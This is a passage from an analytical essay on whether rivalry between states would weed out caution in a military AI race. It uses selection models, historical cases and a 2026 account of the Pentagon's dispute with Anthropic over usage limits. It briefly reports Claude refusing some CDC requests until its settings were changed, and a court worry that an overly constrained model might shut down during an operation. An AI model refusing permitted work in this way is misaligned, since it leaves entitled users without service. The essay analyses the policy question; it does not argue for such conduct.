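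Ukraine had nuclear warheads but could not launch them, because Moscow held the codes. Its engineers might eventually have found a way to bypass the codes, and the country had a missile industry. But it would have had to maintain and later replace ageing warheads during an economic collapse, while both Washington and Moscow pressed it to give them up. Developing a usable deterrent would have taken a long time, and Russia might have attacked the programme before it succeeded.

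The link between disarmament and invasion looks even weaker when other former Soviet republics are considered. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads on their soil in the same years as Ukraine, and Russia has invaded neither. Georgia had no such arsenal to give up, and Russia invaded it in 2008. Location and political alignment explain this pattern at least as well as disarmament does. In E-International Relations' *Interview* after Russia seized Crimea, Fazal described Ukraine as in some ways a buffer between NATO and Russia, and was "not surprised" that Russia had begun taking pieces of it.

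Disarmament may still have harmed Ukraine, because a working deterrent, had one existed by 2014, would probably have made Russia more careful. But Ukraine is not a case of state death, and it was choosing whether to own nuclear weapons, not how carefully to handle them. If it had kept its warheads and fitted them with better locks, it would have been both cautious and nuclear-armed. Removing the warheads was also partly a safety measure, because they were nearing the end of their working lives and Ukraine lacked the facilities to service them.

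The AI parallel is therefore a state that gives up military AI altogether. A state that fields the same systems as its rivals after an extra year of testing is exposed only for that year, and how much this matters depends on whether a rival can do something decisive in the meantime.

### The evidence on safety-cutting

There is almost no direct evidence that doing or skipping safety work affects whether a state survives. Even if someone coded every government's testing rules since 1945, they would have only about four violent state deaths to analyse. If half of all states were cautious, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four were cautious by luck alone. Hardly anyone would also argue that any of the four fell because it tested its weapons too thoroughly.

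Military history offers examples of poor testing, but they affected battles and campaigns rather than the survival of states. The United States entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that the Navy had barely tested with live warheads because each torpedo was so expensive. It ran too deep, its magnetic detonator often went off too early, and its contact detonator could fail on a direct hit. The Navy did not fix all the faults until late 1943. It had limited testing to save money, not time, so this is not a pure case of safety-cutting. The lack of testing left the Navy without an effective Mark 14 for nearly two years, but it never put the survival of the United States in doubt.

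The Soviet Union after Chernobyl is the closest thing to a state that died from neglecting safety. In April 1986, a reactor at the nuclear power station exploded during an experiment that operators ran with some safety systems switched off. Some Soviet specialists already knew about flaws in the reactor's design. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wrote in 2006 that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the country's collapse. It discredited the authorities and strengthened the independence movement in Ukraine. But the Soviet Union also had falling oil revenues, a failing economic reform and nationalist revolts from the Baltic to the Caucasus, and Gorbachev had some reason to prefer an explanation other than his own decisions. The reactor was also civilian, and no rival conquered the country while it was weak. Still, if Gorbachev was right, the state died partly because it was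 careless, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument that competition in an AI race weeds out cautious states.

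## How fast selection by state death could work

Even if caution does make a state more likely to die, contrary to the evidence so far, the argument about AI races holds only if these deaths make cautious states rare before the race is over. How long that would take depends mainly on the gap between the yearly death rates of cautious and reckless states.

### From half of all states to a tenth

Let d_c be the share of cautious states that die each year, and d_r the share of reckless ones. Assume that new states copy the existing mix, so if 40 per cent of states are cautious, 40 per cent of newcomers are too. The odds of caution are the number of cautious states divided by the number of reckless ones. Newcomers leave these odds unchanged, so the odds move only because the two groups die at different rates. After t years they have shrunk by the factor

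exp(−(d_c − d_r)t)

When half of all states are cautious, the odds are 1. When a tenth are, the odds are 1/9. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the fall from half to a tenth takes

2.2/(d_c − d_r) years

If the gap is 0.05 percentage points a year, this comes to about 4,400 years. A gap of 1 point gives 220 years, and a gap of 10 points gives 22. For a given gap, the overall rate of state death makes no difference. Even a century of constant conquest would not change the odds if cautious and reckless states fell equally often.

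Nobody has measured the gap, but the hazard rates already given for states and firms limit how large it could have been. The table shows how long the cautious share would take to fall from half to a tenth under two pessimistic assumptions. In the third column, cautious states die at the observed rate and reckless ones never die. The last column is more pessimistic, since it keeps the total number of deaths at the observed level but assumes that only cautious states die. This doubles each cautious state's risk at the start, when half of all states are cautious, and the risk rises further as the same number of deaths falls on fewer of them. The time is then about 0.59 divided by the overall death rate.

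| Group | Deaths per year | Only cautious members die, at this rate | Total deaths match this rate, all of them cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States since 1945, violent deaths | 0.017% | 13,000 years | 3,500 years |
| The same, with Afghanistan, Iraq, Hyderabad and Tibet | 0.05% | 4,400 years | 1,200 years |
| States 1816–1945, violent deaths | 0.6% | 370 years | 100 years |
| States 1816–1945, all deaths, with 120 small states added | 1.4% | 160 years | 42 years |
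| Listed companies, bankruptcy or liquidation | 0.5% | 440 years | 120 years |
| Listed companies, all exits | 6% | 37 years | 10 years |
| All US businesses | 13% | 17 years | 5 years |

It is reasonable to expect competition to remove unfit small businesses quickly, if the unfit are the ones that close. At the rate states have died since 1945, removing unfit states would take more than a thousand years, even under the harshest assumption.

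The true gap must be far smaller than these assumptions allow, because states die for many reasons that have nothing to do with how they test weapons. Samuel Bagg (2017) argues more generally, in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, that so many pressures act on human practices at once that it is very hard to work out how much any one of them contributes. If caution raised a state's risk of violent death by 20 per cent, and the overall rate stayed at 0.05 per cent, the share of cautious states would take about 24,000 years to fall from half to a tenth.

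The gap could also be negative, meaning that reckless states would die more often than cautious ones. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that nations that lose the initial sprint to advanced AI but manage its risks better could pull ahead later. Caution would then spread by the same formula, but just as slowly, even if disasters were what killed the reckless states.

One weakness of the formula is that it assumes a steady death rate. A burst of state deaths like the one in Europe between 1938 and 1945 could produce as much selection in a few years as the steady rate would in centuries, if it mainly eliminated cautious states. In that war, though, a state's survival depended more on its location than on its policy.

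### Governments that change course

So far, each state has kept the same policy until it died. Suppose instead that every state has a chance m each year of switching, from cautious to reckless or the other way. Deaths push the cautious share down. Switching pushes it back towards half, since the larger group always has more members to lose. Close to one half, deaths lower the share each year by a quarter of the gap in death rates, and switching raises it by 2m times its distance below one half. The two balance when the cautious share is about

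1/2 − (d_c − d_r)/(8m)

With a gap of 0.05 points and a 10 per cent yearly chance of switching, the share of cautious states settles at 49.9 per cent. It stays there however long the race lasts, so the 4,400 years no longer matter. Even with a gap of 10 points, which would be extreme for businesses, more than a third of states would remain cautious.

This is because governments usually abandon caution before it can lead to state death. At this rate of switching, a spell of caution lasts about ten years, while an extra risk of death of 0.05 per cent a year amounts to one death every 2,000 years on average. About 199 out of 200 cautious spells therefore end because the government changes its policy, and one ends because the added risk destroys the state. A state that is cautious today has only a 51 per cent chance of being cautious in twenty years.

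Some human traits last long enough for selection to affect how common they are. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* used family trees of languages to estimate how often inherited customs change, such as whether couples live with the husband's or the wife's relatives. The median of 48 estimates from the Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European families was 2.9 changes in 10,000 years. If caution were that stable, a gap of 0.05 points would eventually reduce the share of cautious states to about 31 per cent. Rules for testing military software don't last nearly that long. A deeper habit, such as civilian control of the armed forces, might last for centuries and make a government more careful as a side effect, but selection would still need thousands of years.

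Equal switching rates in both directions were also an assumption. If cautious governments turn reckless at 11 per cent a year and reckless ones turn cautious at 9 per cent, the cautious share settles at 45 per cent even if no states die. This small difference in switching rates has about eighty times the effect of a 0.05-point gap in death rates.

### Chance among a few leading states

The formulas describe averages over many states, but an AI race may have only a handful of serious contenders. If there are five leading powers, three cautious and two reckless, and the violent death rate is 0.05 per cent a year, the chance that at least one of them dies within twenty years is about 5 per cent. State death would therefore very probably have no effect on the mix of cautious and reckless powers in that time.

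If deaths did come, luck would largely decide which policy prevailed among five powers. Suppose that caution raises a power's risk of death by 20 per cent, and that a newcomer replaces each dead power and copies the policy of one of the others at random. If this continues until all five have the same policy, the probability that they are all reckless is 0.51, compared with 0.40 if caution made no difference to the risk. In a group of 100 with the same starting mix, the same 20 per cent increase in risk raises that probability to 0.999.

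*Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations* reports a similar pattern in a model of genes that have to keep up with a changing culture. Differences in fitness matter less in small populations, and when those differences are slight, drift dominates. Cultural change weakens selection further. In a population of 500 whose culture changes about every ten generations, a favoured gene is only about a third as likely to take over as it would be without cultural change. The best level of caution for states could also shift with different uses of military AI, since skipping tests might help with cheap drones but be disastrous in a missile-warning system.

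Deaths can also make the survivors more alike without any selection. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity in the Paleolithic* simulated small groups whose customs had no effect on survival and found that frequent group extinction could still greatly affect how diverse those customs were.

### Clans in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether customs that help a whole group could spread because groups without them die out. They estimated how fast this could happen from records of how often clans in New Guinea disappeared. According to Peter Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7 per cent.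 Typically a clan lost a war with a neighbour and its members scattered to relatives in other clans.

The median is about 0.7 per cent a year, almost exactly the rate at which states died between 1816 and 1945. The lowest figure, about 0.065 per cent a year, is above every estimate here of the rate at which states have died violently since 1945.

*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) cites Soltis and colleagues' work for the conclusion that a cultural trait probably needs upwards of 500 years to spread through conflict between groups. The formula for states gives a similar answer when applied to clans. If clans without a useful custom died at the median rate and clans with it never died, the custom would need about 600 years to spread from a tenth of clans to nine-tenths. States since 1945 have died violently at less than a tenth of the clans' rate, so a change that takes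 500 years among clans would take more than 5,000 years among states.

This estimate of centuries is inferred from the rate at which groups died out, and nobody observed a custom spreading. Richerson, Boyd and Joseph Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs might have been favoured. They also point out that when a defeated clan broke up, most of its members survived and joined other groups. State death is similar in that it usually leaves the population alive. Officials of a conquered state could bring its safety practices into the conqueror's ministries, although the conqueror has little obligation to listen to them.

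Group conflict can work faster than this. Richerson and colleagues describe the Nuer, cattle herders in southern Sudan, whose marriage-payment customs helped them maintain larger tribes than the neighbouring Dinka and so bring more fighters to a dispute. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and absorbed many Dinka families. This was much quicker than waiting for scattered clans to fail, because one group with a large advantage kept taking over its neighbours. Selection in an AI race would be comparably fast only if one state kept conquering others, and no state has done that since 1945.

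Turchin adds that harsh competition at one level can coexist with almost none at the level above. By one estimate, 35 per cent of men among the Mae Enga, one of the peoples in the study, died from war. Yet New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages, because clans fought other clans within their own language group and whole language groups very rarely disappeared. Turchin attributes this to mountains and forest that kept wars small. AI could show the same pattern, with products and companies replacing one another every few years while the states they operate in survive.

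### Twenty years of state deaths

Forecasts for advanced AI run to years or decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. AI has advanced a lot since 2023, and a survey taken now would probably give an even earlier date.

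Even 2047 is only 21 years away. If half of all states are cautious today, none changes policy, and only cautious states die, a violent death rate of 0.05 per cent a year would leave the cautious share at 49.5 per cent in 2047. At the violent death rate of 1816–1945, it would be about 43 per cent. For the share to fall to 10 per cent by then under the same assumptions, about 2.8 per cent of all states would have to die every year. That is five or six countries a year, whereas between two and six states have died violently in the eighty years since 1945.

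The calculation counts every state equally and ignores differences in growth between survivors, which can shift power much faster than deaths do.

### When selection is too weak

Competition rarely kills states, but this does not make them safe from bad policies. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *Our Big Oops* that weak selection is itself the danger, because harmful habits can then spread without anything to stop them.

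Hanson compares cultural evolution to steering a car. A driver stays on the road if the corrections are quick and accurate enough for the speed and the bends. A culture likewise needs enough variety and enough selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and with its own random changes. Three centuries ago, in Hanson's account, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon removed any that went wrong. Since then the world has begun to change much faster, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite culture, and peace and wealth have made failure survivable. "Cultures hardly ever die anymore", Hanson writes. Harmful norms can therefore build up, partly by chance and partly because people slide back towards habits that selection had once suppressed. (Only the first of these is drift in the sense of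 random change.)

This rests on the premise, set out in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. The premise is disputable because, according to *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, people often notice that their group is working badly and change its rules themselves. In the 1970s, overfishing was ruining the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. After a decade of trial and error, and without copying or being replaced by a more successful village, the fishermen settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheats easy to catch.

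Hanson also exempts technology and business practices, which he thinks still evolve well because individuals can easily try something different. A weapons-testing rule seems closer to a business practice, since one ministry can tighten or drop it alone. His worry applies better to norms that governments share, such as the expectation that a person approve every strike. If that norm weakened everywhere at once, no careful state would be left as an example, and the occasional death of a reckless state would come too late to restore it.

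Adaptive traits are not always good, either. If cutting safety helped states survive, strong selection would spread it, and Hanson's remedy of more competition would make an AI race more dangerous. Under weak selection, careful and careless governments can both expect to survive for a very long time, so governments can be cautious, but selection doesn't make them so.

Whether such a government corrects itself then depends on whether it can see the damage. The fishermen of Alanya could see their catches shrinking. A government that can hide the damage, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, has less reason to change.

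## Losing rank or losing office without state death

A state can lose most of its power and still exist. Waltz relied on this in 1986 to answer critics who objected that states hardly ever die. He replied that firms in an oligopoly seldom go bankrupt either, but their "fortunes nevertheless rise and fall", and so do those of great powers. On this view, a cautious state in an AI race would survive, but perhaps with too little influence for its caution to affect how the leading powers used military AI.

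Rendall calls this a good reply and bases a new version of the evolutionary theory on it. Almost any state can survive, but few can survive as great powers, so the theory should focus on the traits that help states become and remain great powers.

### Influence instead of survival

In biology, a trait is common if many organisms carry it, but in markets and world politics size matters too. Corner shops outnumber branches of Walmart, but the giant firms define the market. Similarly, more states resemble Romania than Russia, but the larger states have more influence. Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. Because the measure is expected influence, swaying one crisis by luck does not make a state fitter. Influence also differs from power, since a state may leave its power unused, as the United States largely did between the world wars.

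The Price equation works with this definition if we weight each state by its power and let w measure the growth of that power instead of survival. Cautious states can then lose relative power every year even if none of them dies.

Rendall expects competition for influence to favour risk-takers, and compares great powers to the people at the top tables of the casino in Monte Carlo. Most gamblers lose money, but nobody reaches those tables without betting heavily. Alchian made a similar point about firms. To see how this could work for states, suppose twenty middling powers start out equal. Ten play safe and keep the power they have. The other ten gamble, each with a one in five chance of tripling its power and a four in five chance of halving it. On average, a gambler ends up exactly as strong as a cautious state. But the chance that at least one gambler wins is 89 per cent, so the strongest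 state at the end is very probably a risk-taker.

The effect depends on many states gambling. If there are only two rivals and one gambles on these terms, it finishes ahead one time in five. An AI race between the United States and China is closer to the two-rival case, and both countries are already leading powers.

### Sweden and Prussia

Rendall's main historical comparison is between Sweden, which dropped out of great-power politics after the seventeenth century, and Prussia, which did not. Sweden had three fairly quiet centuries and little say in Europe's affairs. Prussia became the core of a German state that twice tried to dominate Europe and was then partitioned. Sweden is the better model for a state that wants security more than influence, and Prussia is better if the priorities are reversed. Helmuth von Moltke the younger, chief of the German general staff, clearly didn't put security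 first when he complained during the 1911 crisis over Morocco that if Germany backed down it could make money in peace and "develop into ninnies".

Sweden lost its rank by gambling, not through caution. Prussia also gambled and could easily have lost its rank, but it was luckier. Charles XII of Sweden invaded Russia in 1708 and lost his army at Poltava the next year, and by 1721 Sweden had lost most of its Baltic empire. Frederick the Great of Prussia started a war in 1756 that set Austria, France and Russia against him. He was close to defeat in early 1762 when the Russian empress died and her successor, who admired him, made peace.

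They also gambled on wars rather than on untested weapons. Prussia had used its breech-loading needle gun for about 25 years by the time it beat Austria in 1866.

### How quickly rank can change

Take two states with equal power, and let the reckless one grow faster than the cautious one by g a year. After t years, the reckless state's share of their joint power is

1/(1 + exp(−gt))

| Growth advantage of the reckless state | Its share after 10 years | Its share after 20 years | Time to reach 90% |
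| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points a year | 51.2% | 52.5% | 440 years |
| 1 point | 52.5% | 55% | 220 years |
| 2 points | 55% | 60% | 110 years |
| 5 points | 62% | 73% | 44 years |
| 10 points | 73% | 88% | 22 years |

If two states began with equal power and the cautious one grew 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly, it would still have 47.5 per cent of their joint power after two decades, easily enough to remain a rival. If the gap were 10 points, it would have 12 per cent, and its views on military AI would have little influence. The outcome therefore depends on how much faster a state could grow by cutting safety.

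Gaps near the top of that range do occur. China's economy grew about eight percentage points a year faster than the American economy between 1990 and 2010. But China started much poorer and could adopt methods that richer countries already used. Two leading powers have no such difference if both use advanced AI, though they could if one stayed out of AI altogether.

Even a small loss of rank may matter to a government. Garlick argues that concern for status and hierarchy is part of evolved human nature, so leaders may fight hard over a few percentage points that don't endanger anyone. That would give them a stronger motive to avoid losing rank without making the loss itself any larger.

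### What cutting safety could add

Safety work mostly delays a state's adoption of AI, which is different from permanently slowing its growth. Suppose a new generation of AI adds 10 percentage points to a country's yearly growth, far more than any earlier technology, and a cautious state adopts it one year late. The reckless state grows 10 points faster during that year. After that, both grow at the same rate, and the reckless state's share stays at 52.5 per cent.

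The cautious state's lag grows over time if each generation of AI needs its own round of tests. A state whose testing adds a month to every year of development advances at twelve-thirteenths of its rival's pace. If AI adds 10 percentage points to the rival's annual growth, it adds about 9.2 to the cautious state's, and the rival has 54 per cent of their joint power after 20 years. For a growth gap of 10 points to last 20 years, the cautious state would have to gain almost nothing from AI.

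Some safety measures need little extra computing, and the amount is falling. In early 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that a filter to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons raised the computing needed to run them by 23.7 per cent. In January 2026 it reported that a redesigned version added about 1 per cent. Testing can be a larger burden. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with a newer model. If two states began with equal output and the reckless one saved six months by skipping tests on a technology that added 10 percentage points to annual growth, it would end up with 51.2 per cent of their combined output. The Anthropic and OpenAI models are commercial products, though, and weapons that select their own targets should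 need longer tests.

Safeguards can also hinder users. In 2025 a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until the company and its partners changed the settings.

Failures can offset the gains from moving fast. In August 2025 Reuters reported that two of the US Navy's drone boats had collided during a test off California, weeks after another had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The Pentagon suspended a contract worth close to $20 million with a company that supplied control software. These setbacks are trivial for the United States, but a larger failure could easily outweigh the time saved. If recklessness adds 0.5 percentage points to a state's yearly growth but brings a 5 per cent yearly risk of an accident that destroys a tenth of its power, the state gains nothing on average.

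A month's lead in developing a weapon that gives its first owner a decisive advantage could matter more than these economic growth figures suggest. If no state develops such a weapon, a competent state that tests its AI carefully should keep most of its rank for decades.

### Voters who want security

Leaders compete for office at home while their states compete abroad, and different traits may help in each contest. Biologists call this multilevel selection. Rendall argues that most people would rather keep what they have than risk it for national influence, especially when they would bear the burden of a war themselves. In a democracy, they tend to choose leaders who put security first. This should reduce democracies' influence, yet democracies have done well.

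Rendall explains this by comparing democracies with worker-managed firms, which can survive without maximising profit, perhaps because members who share the earnings work better. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union competed harder than the Western democracies but had a smaller economy. A state with more computing power and better engineers could likewise keep up while doing safety work that would make a weaker rival fall behind if it did the same.

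Domestic politics can hold back a militarily useful innovation even in a monarchy. Mass nationalism made Napoleon's armies much stronger, but other European rulers were slow to encourage it because it threatened their thrones. Some authoritarian leaders might similarly be wary of autonomous AI because an army of machines could obey whoever controls the software.

Voters who want security do not necessarily want more testing, however. If they fear a rival, they may want new weapons sooner. They may also fail to reward prevention, because nobody sees the accidents it prevents. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Voters would probably give a president just as little credit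 for funding a year of weapons trials.

### Leaders who lose wars

States replace their leaders far more often than they die. A dataset that Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza published in 2009 lists more than 3,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, which is roughly one new leader per state every four years. Selection among leaders could therefore be fast enough to matter in an AI race if defeat or decline removed the cautious ones.

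Defeat in war endangers leaders, but how much depends on the regime. Alexandre Debs and Goemans concluded in 2010 that the outcome of a war has relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in office, and that these leaders fare better after leaving than dictators, who risk prison, exile or death. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans argue that leaders who expect their opponents to remove them by force have much to gain and little to lose from a war, while those who expect to leave through an election have the opposite incentive.

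The threat of punishment can make a leader more reckless. Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that partly repressive governments may face severe punishment even after a modest defeat, so they prefer a small chance of victory to a compromise. Germany's decision in 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without warning fits this pattern. It might have starved Britain into peace, but instead it brought the United States into the war.

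Many leaders who fell after a defeat had taken risks with their neighbours. Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's junta, lost power within days of his army's surrender in the Falklands. But the leader to blame for a defeat is often not the one punished. Three months after Pakistan withdrew from Kargil in 1999, its army overthrew the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and replaced him with Pervez Musharraf, the general who had planned the Kargil operation. Saddam Hussein kept power for twelve years after his defeat in Kuwait.

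Ministers can also lose office for being too slow to arm, as happened in Britain's "shell crisis" of 1915. In May, newspapers blamed a failed attack in France on a shortage of high-explosive shells. The scandal, together with a quarrel over the Gallipoli campaign, forced the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, to replace his Liberal government with a coalition. A new Ministry of Munitions greatly raised output, but inexperienced factories and hurried inspection let many bad shells through. By a common estimate, up to 30 per cent of the shells that British guns fired before the Battle of the Somme in 1916 failed to explode. Others burst in the barrel and killed the gunners.

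The AI argument depends on this kind of process, in which a government lost office for falling behind and within about a year its successor was sending poorly inspected shells to the front. As a result, infantry on the Somme attacked trenches that the shells had failed to destroy.

Leaders seem more likely to lose office through a failed gamble abroad than through too much caution, but no dataset records how thoroughly their governments tested weapons. The shell crisis suggests that voters and newspapers notice a shortage sooner than poor inspection.

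### Leaders whom foreigners remove

A rival can remove a government without ending the state. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes counts 120 leaders removed by foreign powers between 1816 and 2011. By the state-year counts used earlier, that is about 0.8 per cent of states a year, close to the rate at which states died before 1945. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his vice-president took over.

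Removing another state's leader is a clumsy way to impose a policy. Downes finds that it makes civil war more likely, partly because the defeated army may scatter and fight on. The new leader also has to satisfy both a foreign patron and the population at home, who often want opposite things.

Libya best supports the view that restraint gets leaders removed. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. But the revolt began inside Libya, and Gaddafi had been years away from a working bomb. Libya also differs from a state that tests a weapon for longer, because Libya, like Ukraine, gave its weapons up.

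A new leader can also change how cautious a state is after coming to office for unrelated reasons. In October 2024 President Joe Biden's administration issued a framework that banned some military uses of AI. American voters then elected Donald Trump after a campaign mostly about prices and immigration. In January 2026 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hardly anyone had voted on military AI, so this change is drift, and another election could reverse it just as quickly.

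### The Department of War and Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy required the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. This led to an attempt to remove a cautious supplier, Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the attempt.

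American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or switch it off.

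On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category that Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed within a week.

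*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that two more rivals to Anthropic's models had reached the department's own AI service by the end of August. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), officials were about to finish moving their classified work to other suppliers. In about seven months, the department had nearly ended its use of AI under Anthropic's limits, and no company had to close. State death would need millennia to produce a comparable change among states.

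It is less clear that competition between states caused this. The department argued that a supplier's restrictions could endanger operations. But Rita Lin, the judge in California, found in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier and had kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March a senior department official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Other agencies later began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. A capable product seems to have protected the company somewhat, much as a strong economy can protect a cautious state.

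Anthropic lost a second lawsuit, brought under a different law. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with military AI during a war. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. International rivalry can therefore weaken a cautious supplier's position in wartime, even in court.

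The two limits are different kinds of caution. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare keeps a human check, so dropping it to field weapons sooner would be safety-cutting in the strict sense. The ban on mass surveillance protects citizens' rights and has little to do with whether a weapon works. The dispute also did not end the department's testing. The department and its cloud providers had evaluated each Claude model themselves before approving it, and nothing prevents them from doing the same with other companies' models.

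The dispute remains unsettled in early December 2026. The designation that the appeals court upheld still stands. Lin's ruling struck down the parallel designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, describes a brief in which 17 former officials from both parties warned that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

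Anthropic could afford to refuse. It said in February that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so an agreement worth at most $100 million a year was less than 1 per cent of its business. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which would be far more than the agreement was worth. A small defence firm with one large customer would have found it much harder to refuse.

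## Imitation and fear of falling behind

A government may drop safety work to copy a rival whose faster programme seems to be working. It may also start to hurry before the rival has achieved anything, because it fears coming second. Both can happen without any state dying, and without the government first losing a war, an election or its rank.

### How states copy one another's armies

Waltz's theory relies on both elimination and imitation, which Iain Wilson examines in *Darwinian Reasoning and Waltz's Theory of International Politics* (2013). Rendall cites Wilson's point that natural selection concerns whether a trait survives and spreads, whatever happens to the individuals that have it. States seldom produce new states in their own image, but they have "students", other states that copy them. Mass nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germany then copied it and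 eclipsed France, so the trait spread at the expense of the country that had it first. A safety shortcut could spread the same way if it looked successful and other states copied it before it caused an accident.

Barry Posen (1993), in *Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power*, traces how France and Prussia copied each other's armies. The French Republic began mass conscription in 1793. Prussia held back until Napoleon crushed its army at Jena in 1806, and it made military service universal only in 1814. Service was still not universal in practice, because the army kept taking about 40,000 recruits a year until the late 1850s while the population grew from roughly 10 million to 18 million. After the German victory of 1870–71, France passed a new conscription law within two years but kept exemptions for some groups until 1905.

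States can copy foreign armies without first losing a war. João Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, studied how Argentina, Brazil and Chile remade their armies on European lines. Chile had just beaten Peru and Bolivia, but it feared a war of revenge and a stronger Argentina, so it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, in 1885. Argentina responded by hiring German instructors too, and introduced conscription in 1901. Brazil faced less danger and moved later, and in 1919 it turned to France, which by then had defeated Germany. All three copied the winner of the last big war in Europe, with little evidence that the winner's methods suited South America.

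In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that how quickly and widely a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive, and navies need years to learn to operate them, so few countries have ever done so.

| Practice | First user | Later adopter | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
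| Mass conscription | France, 1793 | Prussia, 1814 | 21 years |
| German-style conscription | Germany, by 1870 | France, 1872 | 2 years |
| German-style army training | Germany, by 1870 | Chile, 1885 | 15 years |
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Full-deck aircraft carrier | Britain, 1918 | China, 2012 | 94 years |

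The short delays in the table are mostly between close rivals, which is the relevant case for an AI race. With a delay of two to four years, states could copy each other several times within two decades. Dropping a test costs little money and requires hardly any reorganisation, so by Horowitz's reasoning it should spread faster than any of the innovations in the table, provided other states can see it.

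### Shortcuts that rivals cannot see

Before the Battle of Jutland in 1916, gun crews on British battlecruisers routinely stacked explosive charges outside the magazines and left protective doors open so they could fire faster. Three of the ships blew up during the battle, killing more than 3,300 men. The German navy had changed how it handled charges after a fire nearly destroyed the battlecruiser *Seydlitz* in January 1915. Each navy could count the other's ships and guns, but neither could watch the other's crews pass ammunition, so the Germans had no chance to copy the British shortcut and the British learned nothing from the German accident.

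Skipped software tests are at least as hard to see. From outside, a government can tell only that a rival's system entered service early. The rival may have cut its tests, or it may have had better engineers, more computing power or a stolen design. A government that wrongly assumes its rival cut tests could drop its own to keep up.

A late starter can also move quickly by relying on someone else's careful work. The Soviet Union based its first atomic bomb on the American design that had worked in 1945. Its spies had obtained the design, and using it spared the Soviets some of the work of checking that it was sound. An army that adapts a commercial AI model likewise benefits from the company's testing, though the company has probably not tested the model for use in a missile battery.

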